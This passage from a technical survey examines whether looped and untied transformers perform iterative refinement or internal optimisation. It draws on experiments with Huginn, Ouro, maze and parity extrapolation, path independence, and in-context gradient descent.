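
This resembles gradient descent inside the network, but to first order, any small correction that improves the answer must move in a direction that lowers the loss. The loss also depends on the correct label, which the network does not have when it classifies a new picture. These results are evidence of iterative refinement in untied networks, but they do not show that the layers represent an objective.

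A more direct test is to repeat a block that never had tied weights. If the block's output is in a format it can use as input, a second pass may help. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, ran this test on language models grown during training. They started with a shallow transformer and repeatedly inserted copies of its middle layers, then let the copies train separately. After training, they repeated a block of four middle layers when running the model. This raised accuracy on one task, copying lists of words, by up to a factor of two. The first repetition brought most of the gain, two usually gave the best score, and further repetitions often reduced it. A model trained at full depth from the start rarely benefited from repetition.

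So the layers of a grown model can stay compatible through a long period of separate training. This only partly tests whether untied training finds a shared format, because the copies began with one. The full-depth model is a better test, and its results suggest that the compatibility was weak or that a second pass had nothing useful to add. But *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* cites several methods that improve reasoning by repeating layers of ordinary pretrained models without further training, and it attributes their success to the alignment that residual connections create. Ordinary models therefore have some compatibility between their layers, although how much seems to depend on the model and the layers chosen.

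A short period of training can increase it. Kapl and colleagues trained their 1.7-billion-weight models to repeat one block during the last 15% of training, using text with more mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the full-depth model's score rose from 10.6% with the new text alone to 12.6% with both the new text and the extra pass, and the grown model's score rose from 13.3% to 17.4%. After this training, the full-depth model also handled further repetitions better.

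The grown models also resemble looped ones in that the contribution of attention rises and falls in a four-layer cycle, and both depend more on their later layers than the full-depth model does. But sharing a format between cycles does not make the layers within a cycle interchangeable. Swapping one pair of middle layers did much more damage to a model that looped its entire stack than to the grown or full-depth models. A looped model with separate layers at the beginning and end was about as robust to the swap as those two.

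Kapl and colleagues conclude that growing and looping improve reasoning through a shared form of iterative computation. On their simplest reasoning tasks, the best grown model averaged 48.0%, the best looped model 41.2%, and the full-depth model 34.6%. The gain therefore did not require permanently tied weights, and starting the layers as copies worked better here. The tasks involve copying words and following assignments such as $a=3$, $c=a$, so a model can solve them by passing a value along, without comparing candidates.

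### What Huginn and Ouro do between loops

Huginn and Ouro had tied weights from the start of training, so they can show what a loop carries in practice. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran these and two other looped models for 128 loops on mathematical word problems and measured how far each earlier state was from the final one. The states of Huginn and the other two models settled quickly, while Ouro's kept drifting.

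When a four-layer loop settles, the state after layer one can still differ from the state after layer two, but each returns to its own value on every pass. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point. If a full pass returns a state to itself, the states at every intermediate layer must repeat too. Attention patterns depend on those states and on fixed weights, so they also stop changing from one pass to the next.

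Input injection helps to produce this behaviour. In untrained 12-layer models with random weights, most designs with injection settled and none without it did. For designs that do not normalise the state between layers, the simplest part of an update is

$$h_{t+1}=Ah_t+Be,$$

where $e$ is the injected input. If the largest eigenvalue of $A$ has size $\rho<1$, the influence of the old state fades, while the term $Be$ supplies the input afresh. In a version of the Llama language model that engineers had converted to looping, $\rho$ was 0.48. Ignoring the nonlinear part, only about 5% of the old state's influence would remain after four steps. Ouro has no injection, and its arrangement of normalising steps made even untrained models with injection unstable.

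Blayney and colleagues also measured how widely each layer spreads its attention, on a scale from zero (all on one earlier token) to one (spread equally over all of them). Attention divided evenly among four of 16 available tokens scores $\log 4/\log 16=0.5$. In ordinary transformers, this score follows a characteristic pattern across depth as layers gather context, build up a representation and then refine the prediction of the next word. Ouro and another looped model repeated a similar pattern within each loop, although both were trained with loops from the start. Huginn's pattern didn't match that of any ordinary model that the researchers knew of.

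These results show settling in Huginn and repeated stages in Ouro, but attention patterns do not reveal what a model is calculating. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for calculation steps in Huginn. They used problems such as $2\times3+1$, where a model working step by step would find 6 before 7. They selected 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, then decoded its state after each of 16 loops. If Huginn worked in that order, the intermediate result should have become a likely output first. Instead, both digits quickly became more likely in the early loops, with the final answer ahead.

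In most examples the two digits changed places around the sixth loop, which Lu and colleagues suggest could be a re-evaluation of the answer. They left this question for later work and do not rule out hidden reasoning. Their results also depended heavily on the decoder. Applying the output layer directly to the state after the fourth layer of the loop gave unrelated words such as "friendships", but passing the same state through Huginn's two closing layers first gave digits. The format evidently changes within each loop, so a calculation could be present in a form that neither decoder reads. The study found little sign of step-by-step arithmetic, but this is weak evidence that the model doesn't do it.

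*Per-loop answers from Ouro look more sequential.* *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reads the state using the average effect that a small change at one layer has on a later layer. On a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the readout from the first loop gave words such as "footwear" and "shoe". In the second loop it gave "Italy", which does not appear in the riddle, and later loops kept it. For $47+38$, "eighty" appeared from the second loop, but the answer settled only in the fourth. For an easier question, about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, the answer appeared by the end of the first loop. These are a few chosen examples, but they suggest that Ouro sometimes uses successive loops to build on a partial result.

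Another version of the riddle asked which currency Italy used before 2002, and Ouro correctly answered the lira. The tempting wrong answer, "euro", was most prominent in the second loop and then declined, while "Italy" became steadily more prominent. A search could produce this pattern, since an alternative appears and then fades, but so could recognising the country, if that simply strengthened one association and weakened another. "Italy" is a step towards the answer, not a rival to "euro", and Ouro may not use prominence in the readout as a score for choosing between answers.

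To test whether such concepts affect the answer, the researchers replaced one with another during a run, such as one country with a different country. They counted how often the final answer changed to fit the replacement:

| Ouro loops in which they replaced the concept | Answers that changed to fit |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
| 4 only | 25% |

Replacing a concept only in loop two often had a temporary effect. In the failed cases, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 among all possible next words at the end of that loop, but had dropped to 44 by loop four, when the original answer was back in first place. Ouro had recomputed the original concept from the prompt. A replacement in loop four failed because the original answer was already too firmly established for one loop to displace it.

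As with the shuffle-tracking network that repaired its own errors, this recovery does not necessarily mean that Ouro is pursuing a goal, and it does not require a memory that lasts from loop to loop. Training scores Ouro's prediction at the end of every loop, so each loop converts its results into a form the output layer can read, and the next loop converts them back.

Huginn is trained differently and receives the prompt again on every loop. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, when the prompt asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable from the second or third of 16 loops until the end. To test whether Huginn stores the answer, the researchers changed the injected input partway through the run and left the carried state alone. Cutting the injection to a quarter of its strength or less, even for only the last four loops, made Huginn lose its original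 prediction on all eight test prompts. When they substituted a prompt that differed by one word, the output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests. The old answer faded within about two loops, and the new one was near the top within about four.

Huginn's state therefore retains information only briefly, and the answer persists because the loop keeps recomputing it from the input. This counts against a slow search that relies on results accumulated over many loops, but not against every kind of optimisation. If the data in the least-squares loop changed halfway through, that loop would also move to the new solution and lose the old one. A loop that recognises patterns and settles to an answer would do the same, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these two kinds of loop.

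The study also tested an untied model, Qwen3.6-27B, whose 64 layers nearly match Huginn's effective depth of 68. Qwen also formed intermediate concepts, and replacing them changed its answer to match the replacement in 42% of trials, about as often as in Ouro when the replacement covered all the remaining loops. Untied networks can therefore use intermediate results too. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of tying, because the three models also differ in size and training and the study included only one of each kind.

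One measurement relevant to the shared format compared how a layer's state affects the end of its own loop with how the same layer affects the end of another loop. In Ouro these effects had an average similarity of 0.885, against 0.716 for mismatched layers. In Huginn the similarity was 0.9991, but two settled loops must respond almost identically, so this adds little to the finding that Huginn settles. Although Ouro's layers have similar effects within each loop, their effect on the final output depends on when they run. In their effect on the output, two uses of the same layer were no more alike than two layers picked at random.

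Ouro's drift over 128 loops is compatible with its answers settling within four. Its prediction at the end of the third loop already matches the final one for 92% of tokens. In *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, Luo and Yu (2026) use multiple-choice questions to explain how answers can stay the same while scores change. Suppose options A, B and C have scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, which later become 4, 3 and 3. C's score has risen by 3, far more than A's original lead of 0.5 over B, but A still wins because its own score also rose and C, the only option to gain on A, started furthest behind.

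Luo and Yu looked back over completed runs of Huginn and Ouro for the earliest point at which a test based on later score changes would guarantee the final answer. This point came 22 to 34% of the run earlier when the test accounted for the direction of each change and the gap each option had to close, in addition to any gain from ignoring changes common to all the options. The size of this effect is uncertain because they used only 32 questions from each of two benchmarks. Large score changes between loops therefore need not mean that the model is still choosing between answers. The options and their scores come from the experimenters' readout, and a model could produce them without comparing the options inside the loop.

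### Generated text as a state

A language model generating text is also a loop, whether or not its layers share weights, because the whole network runs again for each token. The state consists of the text and a cache of activations from earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to recalculate them.

The cache does not give an ordinary transformer the kind of memory that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. As *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* explains, information can move only from shallow layers to deeper ones. If the model works something out at layer 30 while reading one token, layer 5 cannot use the result while reading the next. A quantity that needs a new layer of computation at every token is therefore computed deeper in the network each time, until no layers are left. Looping over depth only postpones this. At one update per layer, Ouro's 192 effective layers would allow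 192 updates, although a parallel method might need far fewer layers for the same number of updates.

Written text removes that limit, because the next run reads each new token at the first layer. A model can write an intermediate result, read it back and continue until it runs out of room for text. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, this helped Huginn far more than looping did. When Huginn had to answer GSM8K problems immediately, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, and then stopped improving. When it could write out its reasoning, it reached 24.9% under strict marking and 38.1% under more lenient marking. Its training text may have given it more practice at writing out solutions than at answering immediately, so the gap may not reflect a general limit of looping.

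Text is nevertheless a poor substitute for a hidden memory. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, whereas the activations at one position contain thousands of numbers. The cache holds much more than the tokens do, but the text and the weights completely determine its contents. The model also cannot revise old cache entries and can only add new ones.

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* illustrates the difference with a number-guessing game. A user asked Gemini 3 Fast to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer each guess with "higher" or "lower". The model answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which no number can satisfy. A network with a hidden memory could choose a number at random, keep it and compare each guess with it. Without that memory, the model has to work out a consistent reply from the transcript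 every time. A version that wrote out its thoughts did choose a number, 42, but still answered "lower" when the user guessed 42, so storing a result in text doesn't ensure that the model will use it.

A model's control over the text also varies. During pretraining, people have already written the next token, so the model cannot learn to store useful information by choosing different words. It can learn to store it in the cache, because errors on later tokens affect the training of earlier activations. When the model generates text, it chooses the tokens itself, and reinforcement learning on its own answers can reward it for writing useful intermediate steps. But a user can also add to or edit the text, unlike the activations that a recurrent network passes to itself. Some newer models also pass activations to themselves, by feeding their final activations back in as input instead of turning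 them into a word.

A written chain of reasoning can carry out a search openly, by listing several routes, comparing their lengths and rejecting the longer ones. The text holds the candidates, and the network extends and evaluates them one run at a time. This counts as optimisation by the network and its text together, even if no single run contains a search. Written reasoning also gives an untied transformer most of what statefulness was expected to provide, since the same weights run again for every token and the intermediate results persist after each output.

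## Running more steps than training used

A shared block trained for twelve steps can run a thirteenth time, unlike a network with twelve separate layers, which has no further layer to run. This is the clearest formal difference between the two designs because it holds regardless of what the network learns. Whether the extra step is useful depends on training.

### Parity, one digit per step

The parity counter reads one digit per step and flips its bit at every one. On the string 101101 the bit goes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The final 0 is correct, since the string contains four ones, but a run that stopped after four steps would answer 1. Here are four strings at three different limits:

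| Input | Correct parity | After 4 steps | After 6 steps | After 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1011 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101101 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 10110001 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) | 0 |

A four-step run fails exactly when the unread digits contain an odd number of ones. This happens for half of all longer strings, so accuracy drops to chance as soon as the strings have five digits. The run gets 101100 right only because both unread digits are zeros. Enough extra steps correct every failure, provided the block stops changing its bit once it passes the end of the string. If it went back to the first digit instead, it would have the right answer for 1011 after four steps and the wrong one after six. Losing accuracy by running for too long is called overthinking.

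An untied network that reads one digit per layer fails on the same strings, and running it longer isn't possible. Building it deeper from the start may not help either. A network with 100 layers has enough depth to process 40 digits, but if it is trained only on 32-digit strings, it never has to learn how to process a thirty-third digit.

### The first easy-to-hard experiments

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues trained convolutional networks on small problems and tested them on larger ones. One task was prefix sums, in which the network outputs the running parity at every position of a string. The looped networks repeated a four-layer block, and the untied ones had the same number of layers with separate weights. After training on 32-digit strings, both designs solved over 99% of new strings of that length.

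On 40-digit strings, at an effective depth of 48, the looped networks solved 35.2% and the untied ones 22.8%. With more steps, the looped networks solved over 90%. Untied networks trained with 132, 264 and 528 layers reached at best 53% on 40 digits and 27% on 44, and the 528-layer network achieved neither of these results.

The maze results were similar. The networks were trained on 9×9 mazes and tested on 13×13 mazes. At a depth of 44, looped networks solved 29.7% of the larger mazes and untied networks solved 22.5%. Looped networks trained with 20 steps solved about half, and running five extra steps at test time raised this to over 70%.

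In the same group's other comparison, on mazes of the training size, tied and untied networks had shown almost no difference. On larger mazes they differed even before any extra steps, so they had not learned the same function. Sharing weights therefore did affect which solution training found.

Schwarzschild and colleagues took the answer from whichever step had the highest confidence, which favoured the looped networks by hiding some overthinking. In one maze they illustrate, the output was correct for two steps and then a few pixels flipped.

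### Input injection and progressive training

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, tried to prevent overthinking by using input injection and progressive training. Progressive training runs the block for a random number of steps without computing gradients, then for a random number of further steps with gradients, and scores the result. Because the scored part of the run can begin anywhere, training rewards a step that improves the state from wherever it starts, and a block that did something special on its fifth step would do badly.

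All their looped networks trained with at most 30 steps. These are the best scores each design reached, in per cent:

| Network | 48 digits | 512 digits | 13×13 mazes | 59×59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied, depth of 30 steps | 27.2 | 0 | 38.2 | 0 | 61.2 |
| Looped | 94.6 | 0 | 85.6 | 0 | 78.8 |
| Looped, progressive training | 97.7 | 11.3 | 86.1 | 0 | 82.3 |
| Looped, input injection | 100.0 | 96.2 | 99.9 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
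| Looped, both | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 | 97.3 | 82.7 |

The networks had trained on 32-digit strings, 9×9 mazes and the 600,000 easiest puzzles in a chess collection. With both changes, they also solved 74 of 100 201×201 mazes, and one 801×801 maze in a run of 100,004 layers.

The untied network's score of zero on 512 digits is less informative than its score on 48 digits, because no training could have made the last output depend on the first digit of such a long string. The network has 124 layers, and each lets information travel only one position. The 48-digit test is fairer because 124 layers are more than enough to span the string, and the untied network still solved only 27.2%.

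The table's averages also leave out runs that failed to reach 99% accuracy on their training data, so they don't measure how often training succeeds. Bansal and colleagues dropped 6 of 20 prefix-sum runs that used progressive training alone, one in five of the maze runs with injection, and about half of all chess runs.

In chess, however, most of the looped networks' advantage must come from something other than running longer. With injection alone, accuracy on the harder puzzles peaked at step 29, before the training limit, so the extra steps added nothing. The looped networks also solved 93 to 94% of new puzzles of the training difficulty, against 83% for the untied network.

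Later work explained why input injection matters. For example, a loop that halves its state at every step settles to zero for every input if the input arrives only at the start. If the input $e$ is added at every step, the loop becomes $h_{t+1}=h_t/2+e$ and settles to $2e$, which still depends on the input.

Labovich (2026) proves a general version of this in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*. Without injection, a smooth loop's fixed points are isolated for almost all settings of the weights. The weights alone determine these points, and the input can only affect which one the loop reaches. This dependence on the input is also hard to learn, because the input's effect on the final state shrinks exponentially as the loop settles. With injection, the fixed point can vary smoothly with the input.

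Labovich tested this on single-layer looped transformers. On prefix sums, no configuration without injection solved any 512-digit strings after training on 32-digit ones. Networks without injection did somewhat better on hard sudoku and chess, where the board stays the same size and a list of fixed points learned in training can partly carry over. Adding a rescaling of the state at the end of each pass to injection improved the best score by 13 percentage points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess. Labovich treats a stable, input-dependent fixed point as necessary but not sufficient for reliable extrapolation.

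### Path independence

Where a loop settles can depend on where it starts. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) calls a loop path independent if, for a given input, it ends up with the same behaviour from every starting state. For example, the rule $x_{t+1}=(x_t+1)/2$ approaches 1 from any starting value, so it is path independent, but the rule $x_{t+1}=x_t+1$ is not.

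Parity can go either way. The counter is path dependent, since starting its bit at 1 instead of 0 reverses every answer. A prefix-sum network could instead update all positions at once by

$$p_i \leftarrow p_{i-1}\oplus x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the digit at position $i$, $p_i$ is the running parity there, $p_0$ is always zero, and $\oplus$ gives one when its two inputs differ. The first position is right after one step, the second after two, and so on, whatever the state contained at the start. Once every position is right, more steps change nothing.

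Bansal and colleagues observed similar behaviour when they let networks with injection finish a 48-digit string and then flipped one input digit. The time to correct the answer fell linearly as the flipped digit moved towards the end, as it would if the networks had to recompute every later position in order. Their maze networks with injection also recovered when the researchers replaced the state with one from a different maze, but those without injection never did.

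Anil and colleagues measure path independence by running a loop on two inputs, then rerunning it on each input from the final state it reached on the other. They compare each input's new final state with its old one, and a score of 1 means the two point in the same direction. On 64-digit prefix sums, a network that scored 0.99 solved every string, and one that scored 0.62 solved 67%. On 13×13 mazes, a network that scored 1.00 solved every maze, and one that scored 0.32 solved 87%. When the researchers searched for starting states that would cause errors, accuracy fell to zero in the two low-scoring networks and did not change in the two high-scoring ones.

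They also retrained twelve prefix-sum networks, starting half the examples from random states or varying the number of steps at random. Both methods increased path independence and accuracy on longer strings. Penalising similar final states from different starts reduced both. The penalty result is weaker evidence, because runs that reach the same correct answer tend to have similar final states, so the penalty partly discourages correct answers.

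In Zhang and colleagues' shuffle experiments, a similar measure poorly predicted success on longer sequences. These results are compatible because path independence protects a correct answer without producing one. For example, a block that outputs zeros for every string is perfectly path independent.

### Longer inputs and longer chains in transformers

Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, studied the question in transformers rather than convolutional networks. They matched the number of steps to the length of each problem, so a string of five digits got five steps. They supplied this number during training and in their main tests, but gave no intermediate answers. Because the problems varied in length, the same block was trained to finish after many different numbers of steps.

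The looped networks were trained on parity with up to 20 digits and were nearly perfect beyond 40. On addition and copying, they were also nearly perfect on inputs ten digits longer than any in training, where ordinary transformers of equal training depth failed. A weight-tied transformer that always ran 20 steps did better than the ordinary one on some tasks, but not as well as the networks that varied the number of steps to match the problem.

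Fan and colleagues found that networks for addition, copying, multiplication and listing distinct symbols held the correct answer for some steps after reaching it. Networks for parity and for counting 1s did not, so choosing when to stop mattered more for them. The researchers' hand-written parity program slides the digits past a fixed answer slot and updates the answer as each digit arrives. Only zeros arrive after the last digit, so the program would keep its answer indefinitely. The trained parity networks extrapolated without learning to keep theirs.

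*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports later experiments on binary addition, in which untied transformers with 3 and 60 layers degraded sharply beyond the training lengths. Some looped networks extrapolated much further, but the accuracy of others trained the same way collapsed soon after the training limit. The standard deviation of accuracy on longer inputs was below 0.01 for the untied networks and about 0.09 to 0.12 for the looped ones. Looped networks can learn a solution that extrapolates, but training produces one only some of the time. *DART* (2026) tries to make such solutions more common by changing the training but not the recurrent architecture.

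In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) studied how transformers chain together facts stored in their weights. For example, to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a transformer must first retrieve John Lennon and then his wife. In one experiment, 5% of the facts appeared in training individually but never as part of a two-step question. A four-layer block that ran twice learned to combine these facts, while an untied eight-layer transformer scored zero however long it trained.

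The two networks have equal effective depth, so extra steps cannot explain the gap. Kohli and colleagues suggest that training does not push the untied network to store those facts in its later layers, where the second retrieval happens. A looped network uses the same weights for both retrievals. This is unusually clear evidence that sharing weights leads training to a solution it otherwise misses, although looking up two facts in a row involves no optimisation.

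The networks were also tested on longer chains than those in training. With the usual number of steps, they all struggled. Among networks trained on chains of up to 12 facts, one trained with six steps could reach 14 facts by running longer, and one trained with eight could reach 19. Overthinking then set in, as the right answer's lead over its nearest rival peaked and fell with further steps. The peak was lower for longer chains, so they had less of a lead to lose. Input injection, which had worked well for mazes and prefix sums, did not eliminate overthinking here.

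The output could settle before the network had finished, so stopping when successive outputs barely differed often cut the computation short. Kohli and colleagues got better results by also requiring high confidence before stopping.

### What makes extra steps useful

Convolution may partly explain the early results, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary for extrapolation. It encourages a local procedure by making a network pass information in local steps, and it applies the same filter everywhere, so a rule learned in a small maze also applies in a large one. When Schwarzschild and colleagues spread the filters out, networks could fit strings with fewer layers than digits, which suggests that the reach of the filters shapes the procedure. But the untied networks had the same kind of filters and extrapolated badly, and the looped transformers could extrapolate even though attention can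 connect distant positions in a single layer.

Settling explains why extra steps do no harm, but it alone cannot explain why they help, because a state that settles after processing four digits of a 40-digit string will keep the wrong answer. Fan and colleagues' parity networks show that extra steps can help even when the state doesn't settle.

The remaining explanation is that training found a step that works again on its own output. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) offers causal evidence for this. Its looped transformers were trained on chains of up to 12 links in a knowledge graph, and they used the same operations at later links, one to select the next relation and another to move to the next entity. At link 14 of a 20-link chain, replacing the state that the next operation reads cut accuracy to 9.4%. Learning in Kohli and colleagues' networks also fits this explanation, since one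 needed over 1.3 million updates to master chains of four facts but very few more to reach chains of 19. Zhang and colleagues' networks extended a solved prefix at a constant speed, which also suggests a repeated step.

A step that can be reused may still make errors. Suppose each step has a 99.9% chance of preserving a correct state, and errors are permanent. A network trained with 12 steps would succeed 98.8% of the time and look nearly perfect in training, but its success rate would fall to 61% at 500 steps and 14% at 2,000. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) makes the related point that, on graph problems, training at a fixed depth need not recover an ideal iterative rule. A trained loop can therefore have a limited "extrapolation window" in which more steps help. Path independence widens this window when it lets later steps repair earlier errors.

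### From extrapolation to optimisation

Solving problems at 16 times the training length is good evidence against memorisation, because a table of answers to 9×9 mazes would not contain the answer to a 59×59 maze. It also meets part of the test for a difference in kind, since the same weights solve some problems only when run for more steps. But solving bigger mazes by running more steps does not prove that the network is searching.

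The update rule for computing parity extrapolates to any length, recovers from any starting state and stops changing when it is done, but it has no objective and compares no candidates. These behaviours alone therefore don't show that a network is optimising internally.

A similar procedure can solve mazes, although they seem a better case for search. Each square records, for each of its openings, whether the exit lies beyond it. The record is yes if the next square is the exit or has a yes at any of its other openings. Each square keeps the same record for the start. In a maze without closed loops, a square other than the start or exit is on the path exactly when the start and exit lie beyond different openings. A dead end has no other openings, so the record for the opening into it depends only on the maze, and correct records spread from there one square per step.

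The local rule works on mazes of any size with enough steps, and it recovers when its state is swapped for one from a different maze. Bansal and colleagues took the same recovery in their networks as support for the idea that the networks continually compare the solution with the problem, but the local rule recovers without any such comparison. Recovery is evidence against simple dead-end filling, which cannot reopen a square it has wrongly closed. Neither recovery nor success on larger mazes of the same type distinguishes the local rule from a search.

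A network that really searches can also extrapolate badly, so poor extrapolation doesn't rule out search. Suppose a network scores candidate routes by their distance from the exit and keeps the best four. If every fork splits each route in two, a maze with two forks has four routes, and the network can keep them all. With three forks there are eight, so it must drop half. If the correct route begins by leading away from the exit, the network discards it and cannot recover it with further steps. The network then fails the maze, even though it is optimising just as it does on the mazes it solves.

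How strongly extrapolation suggests that a network searches depends on what else the network might be doing. Suppose that, of 100 networks that solve the training mazes, 40 have memorised patterns, 40 use a local rule and 20 search. If all the networks that search or use a local rule extrapolate, and none of the memorisers do, success on larger mazes raises the chance that a network searches from 20% to 33%. That gain comes entirely from ruling out memorisation. The gain is smaller if some of the searching networks fail on larger mazes because they run out of room for candidates.

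Extra steps helped least in chess, although chess should suit search best of these tasks, since a player can compare moves by looking ahead. Schwarzschild and colleagues plotted one network's confidence in each square as it chose a move. At step 15 it gave weight to several squares for a rook and to a queen check. In later steps it settled on the rook, and then on where to move it. That could be a search discarding alternatives, but an ordinary classifier also spreads its confidence over several answers before settling on one. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to test whether the network works out what happens after each move, as others have tried to do with agents that gain from extra steps in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

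## Gradient descent learned inside transformers

Fitting a linear rule to data is easier to study than solving mazes because researchers can write weights by hand that make a transformer run gradient descent, train another transformer from random weights, and compare the two.

### Regression inside a prompt

A language model that sees a few worked examples in its prompt can often handle a new case, even though its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. Its simplest laboratory version is in-context linear regression. The prompt holds pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ that all follow one hidden rule, $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, and ends with a new input $x_q$, for which the network must predict $w\cdot x_q$.

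Most experiments in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) used ten examples per prompt, each with an input of ten numbers. The researchers drew new coefficients $w$ for every prompt, so a network could not memorise them and had to work them out from the examples during a single run. A network that does this by lowering the squared error step by step is optimising internally, like the least-squares loop.

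### One attention layer as one gradient step

An attention layer scores how well a query from the current position matches a key at each other position, then adds up values from those positions in proportion to the scores. Standard attention first turns the scores into proportions with a function called softmax, while linear attention uses the raw scores.

Suppose gradient descent starts from $w=0$ on the error $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$, with step size $\eta$. After one step the coefficients are $w_1=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction for the new input is

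$$w_1\cdot x_q=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

A linear attention layer can compute the right-hand side directly, with $x_q$ as the query, the $x_i$ as keys, the $y_i$ as values, and output weights that multiply the sum by $\eta/n$. The activations contain the prediction that the coefficients would give, but never the coefficients themselves.

For the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, the hidden coefficient is 2, so the correct value at 3 is 6. With $\eta=0.2$, one gradient step moves the coefficient from 0 to 1, which gives a prediction of 3. The layer multiplies each label by its score, adds the products to get $2\times3+4\times6=30$, and scales the result by 0.1, which also gives 3.

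A second step needs the errors that remain after the first. The first layer computes them by repeating the same calculation at the example positions and subtracting the result from each label, which leaves 1 and 2. A second layer with the same weights uses these errors as its labels. It adds $0.1\times(1\times3+2\times6)=1.5$ to the prediction, for a total of 4.5. The prediction error falls from 6 to 3 to 1.5. Each layer performs one step, and the carried state holds the inputs, the remaining errors and the prediction so far.

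Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer from random weights to test whether it would learn to perform a step of gradient descent. It reached the same loss as a layer hand-built to perform that step with a well-chosen step size. The two layers made almost the same predictions, and both got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. After a rescaling that does not affect the output, the trained weights visibly matched the hand-built ones, and a layer that used the average of the two sets performed equally well. This comparison identifies the operation in the weights, which a probe could not do.

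The layer was trained to run only once, and it soon diverged when applied repeatedly, as did gradient descent with a learning rate tuned for one step. When every update was scaled down to 75% of its size, both kept lowering the error for 50 steps, so the trained layer could also work in a loop.

### The same task with tied and untied layers

With more than one step, the trained networks did better than plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant that they call GD++, which also changes the inputs at each step:

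$$x_j\leftarrow (I-\gamma XX^{\top})\,x_j.$$

$X$ holds the inputs of all the examples, and $\gamma$ is one adjustable number. The change helps because the error has different curvatures in different directions. In directions where the inputs vary a lot, the error rises steeply as the coefficients move away from their best values, so a large step overshoots, but a small step makes slow progress in directions where the inputs vary little. If two directions have curvatures 1 and 4, a correction with $\gamma=0.1$ brings them closer together, to 0.81 and 1.44. The best single step size would leave 28% of the error, compared with 60% without the correction.

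GD++ with a single $\eta$ and a single $\gamma$ almost perfectly matched a looped network that used one layer twice. Matching a network of five untied layers required tuning a separate $\eta$ and $\gamma$ for every layer, ten numbers in all. The untied network had learned a schedule of different steps. This schedule helped more than extra depth, since a tied layer that ran ten times did worse than the five separate layers.

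The evidence for what the untied network computes is weaker, though. Averaging trained and hand-built weights worked for the looped networks but for only some of the untied ones, perhaps because separate layers can rescale each other's results in more ways. The untied networks also matched GD++ less closely far from the training data. Even so, all five layers came to perform recognisable steps of one procedure, so on this task at least, training found an optimiser despite having to learn each iteration separately.

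Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, compared looped and untied versions of a standard transformer with softmax attention. Each prompt had 40 examples with inputs of 20 numbers. The untied network had 12 layers and 9.48 million weights, while the looped one had a single layer and 0.79 million. They trained the looped network with 20 passes through its layer, adding the prompt again at each pass and scoring the outputs of the later passes, including the last. The looped network matched the 12-layer network and came close to the exact least-squares answer.

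The two networks in that comparison differ in both number of weights and depth. With 12 passes, which matches the untied network's depth, the looped network performed worse. It needed about 20 passes to do as well as eight separate layers, so it saved storage but did about two and a half times as many layer evaluations. It did have the advantage of learning from fewer distinct training prompts.

Yang and colleagues trained probes to read the least-squares coefficients from the activations. In the untied network, the probes did best around the tenth layer and then got worse, while in the looped network they improved with every pass. This is consistent with a loop that keeps refining one solution, though it doesn't show how the loop refines it.

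On unfamiliar prompts, the looped network did better when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, and worse when they were three times as large as in training. Yang and colleagues concluded that it had not found an algorithm that works on all inputs. But tripling the inputs multiplies every curvature by nine, and gradient descent with a fixed step size would fail there too, so this failure is weak evidence against gradient descent. The remaining error is harder to reconcile with gradient descent, because the looped network settled close to the answer and stopped improving. On a version of the task in which only three coefficients were nonzero, its error with 40 examples was 0.0006 and the untied network's was 0.0017, while exact least squares reached about $10^{-13}$.

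### One step size or several

A small calculation shows why untied layers can learn a different optimiser. Suppose every training prompt has one direction with curvature 1 and another with curvature 4, but these directions change from prompt to prompt, so a layer cannot learn a separate step size for each. A gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the error in a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$.

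Two untied layers can use step sizes 1 and 1/4. The first removes all the error where the curvature is 1 and the second removes all the error where it is 4:

$$(1-1)(1-\tfrac14)=0,\qquad (1-4)(1-1)=0.$$

The first layer triples the error in the steep direction before the second removes it, so a researcher who looked only at the error after the first layer might conclude that the network was not optimising.

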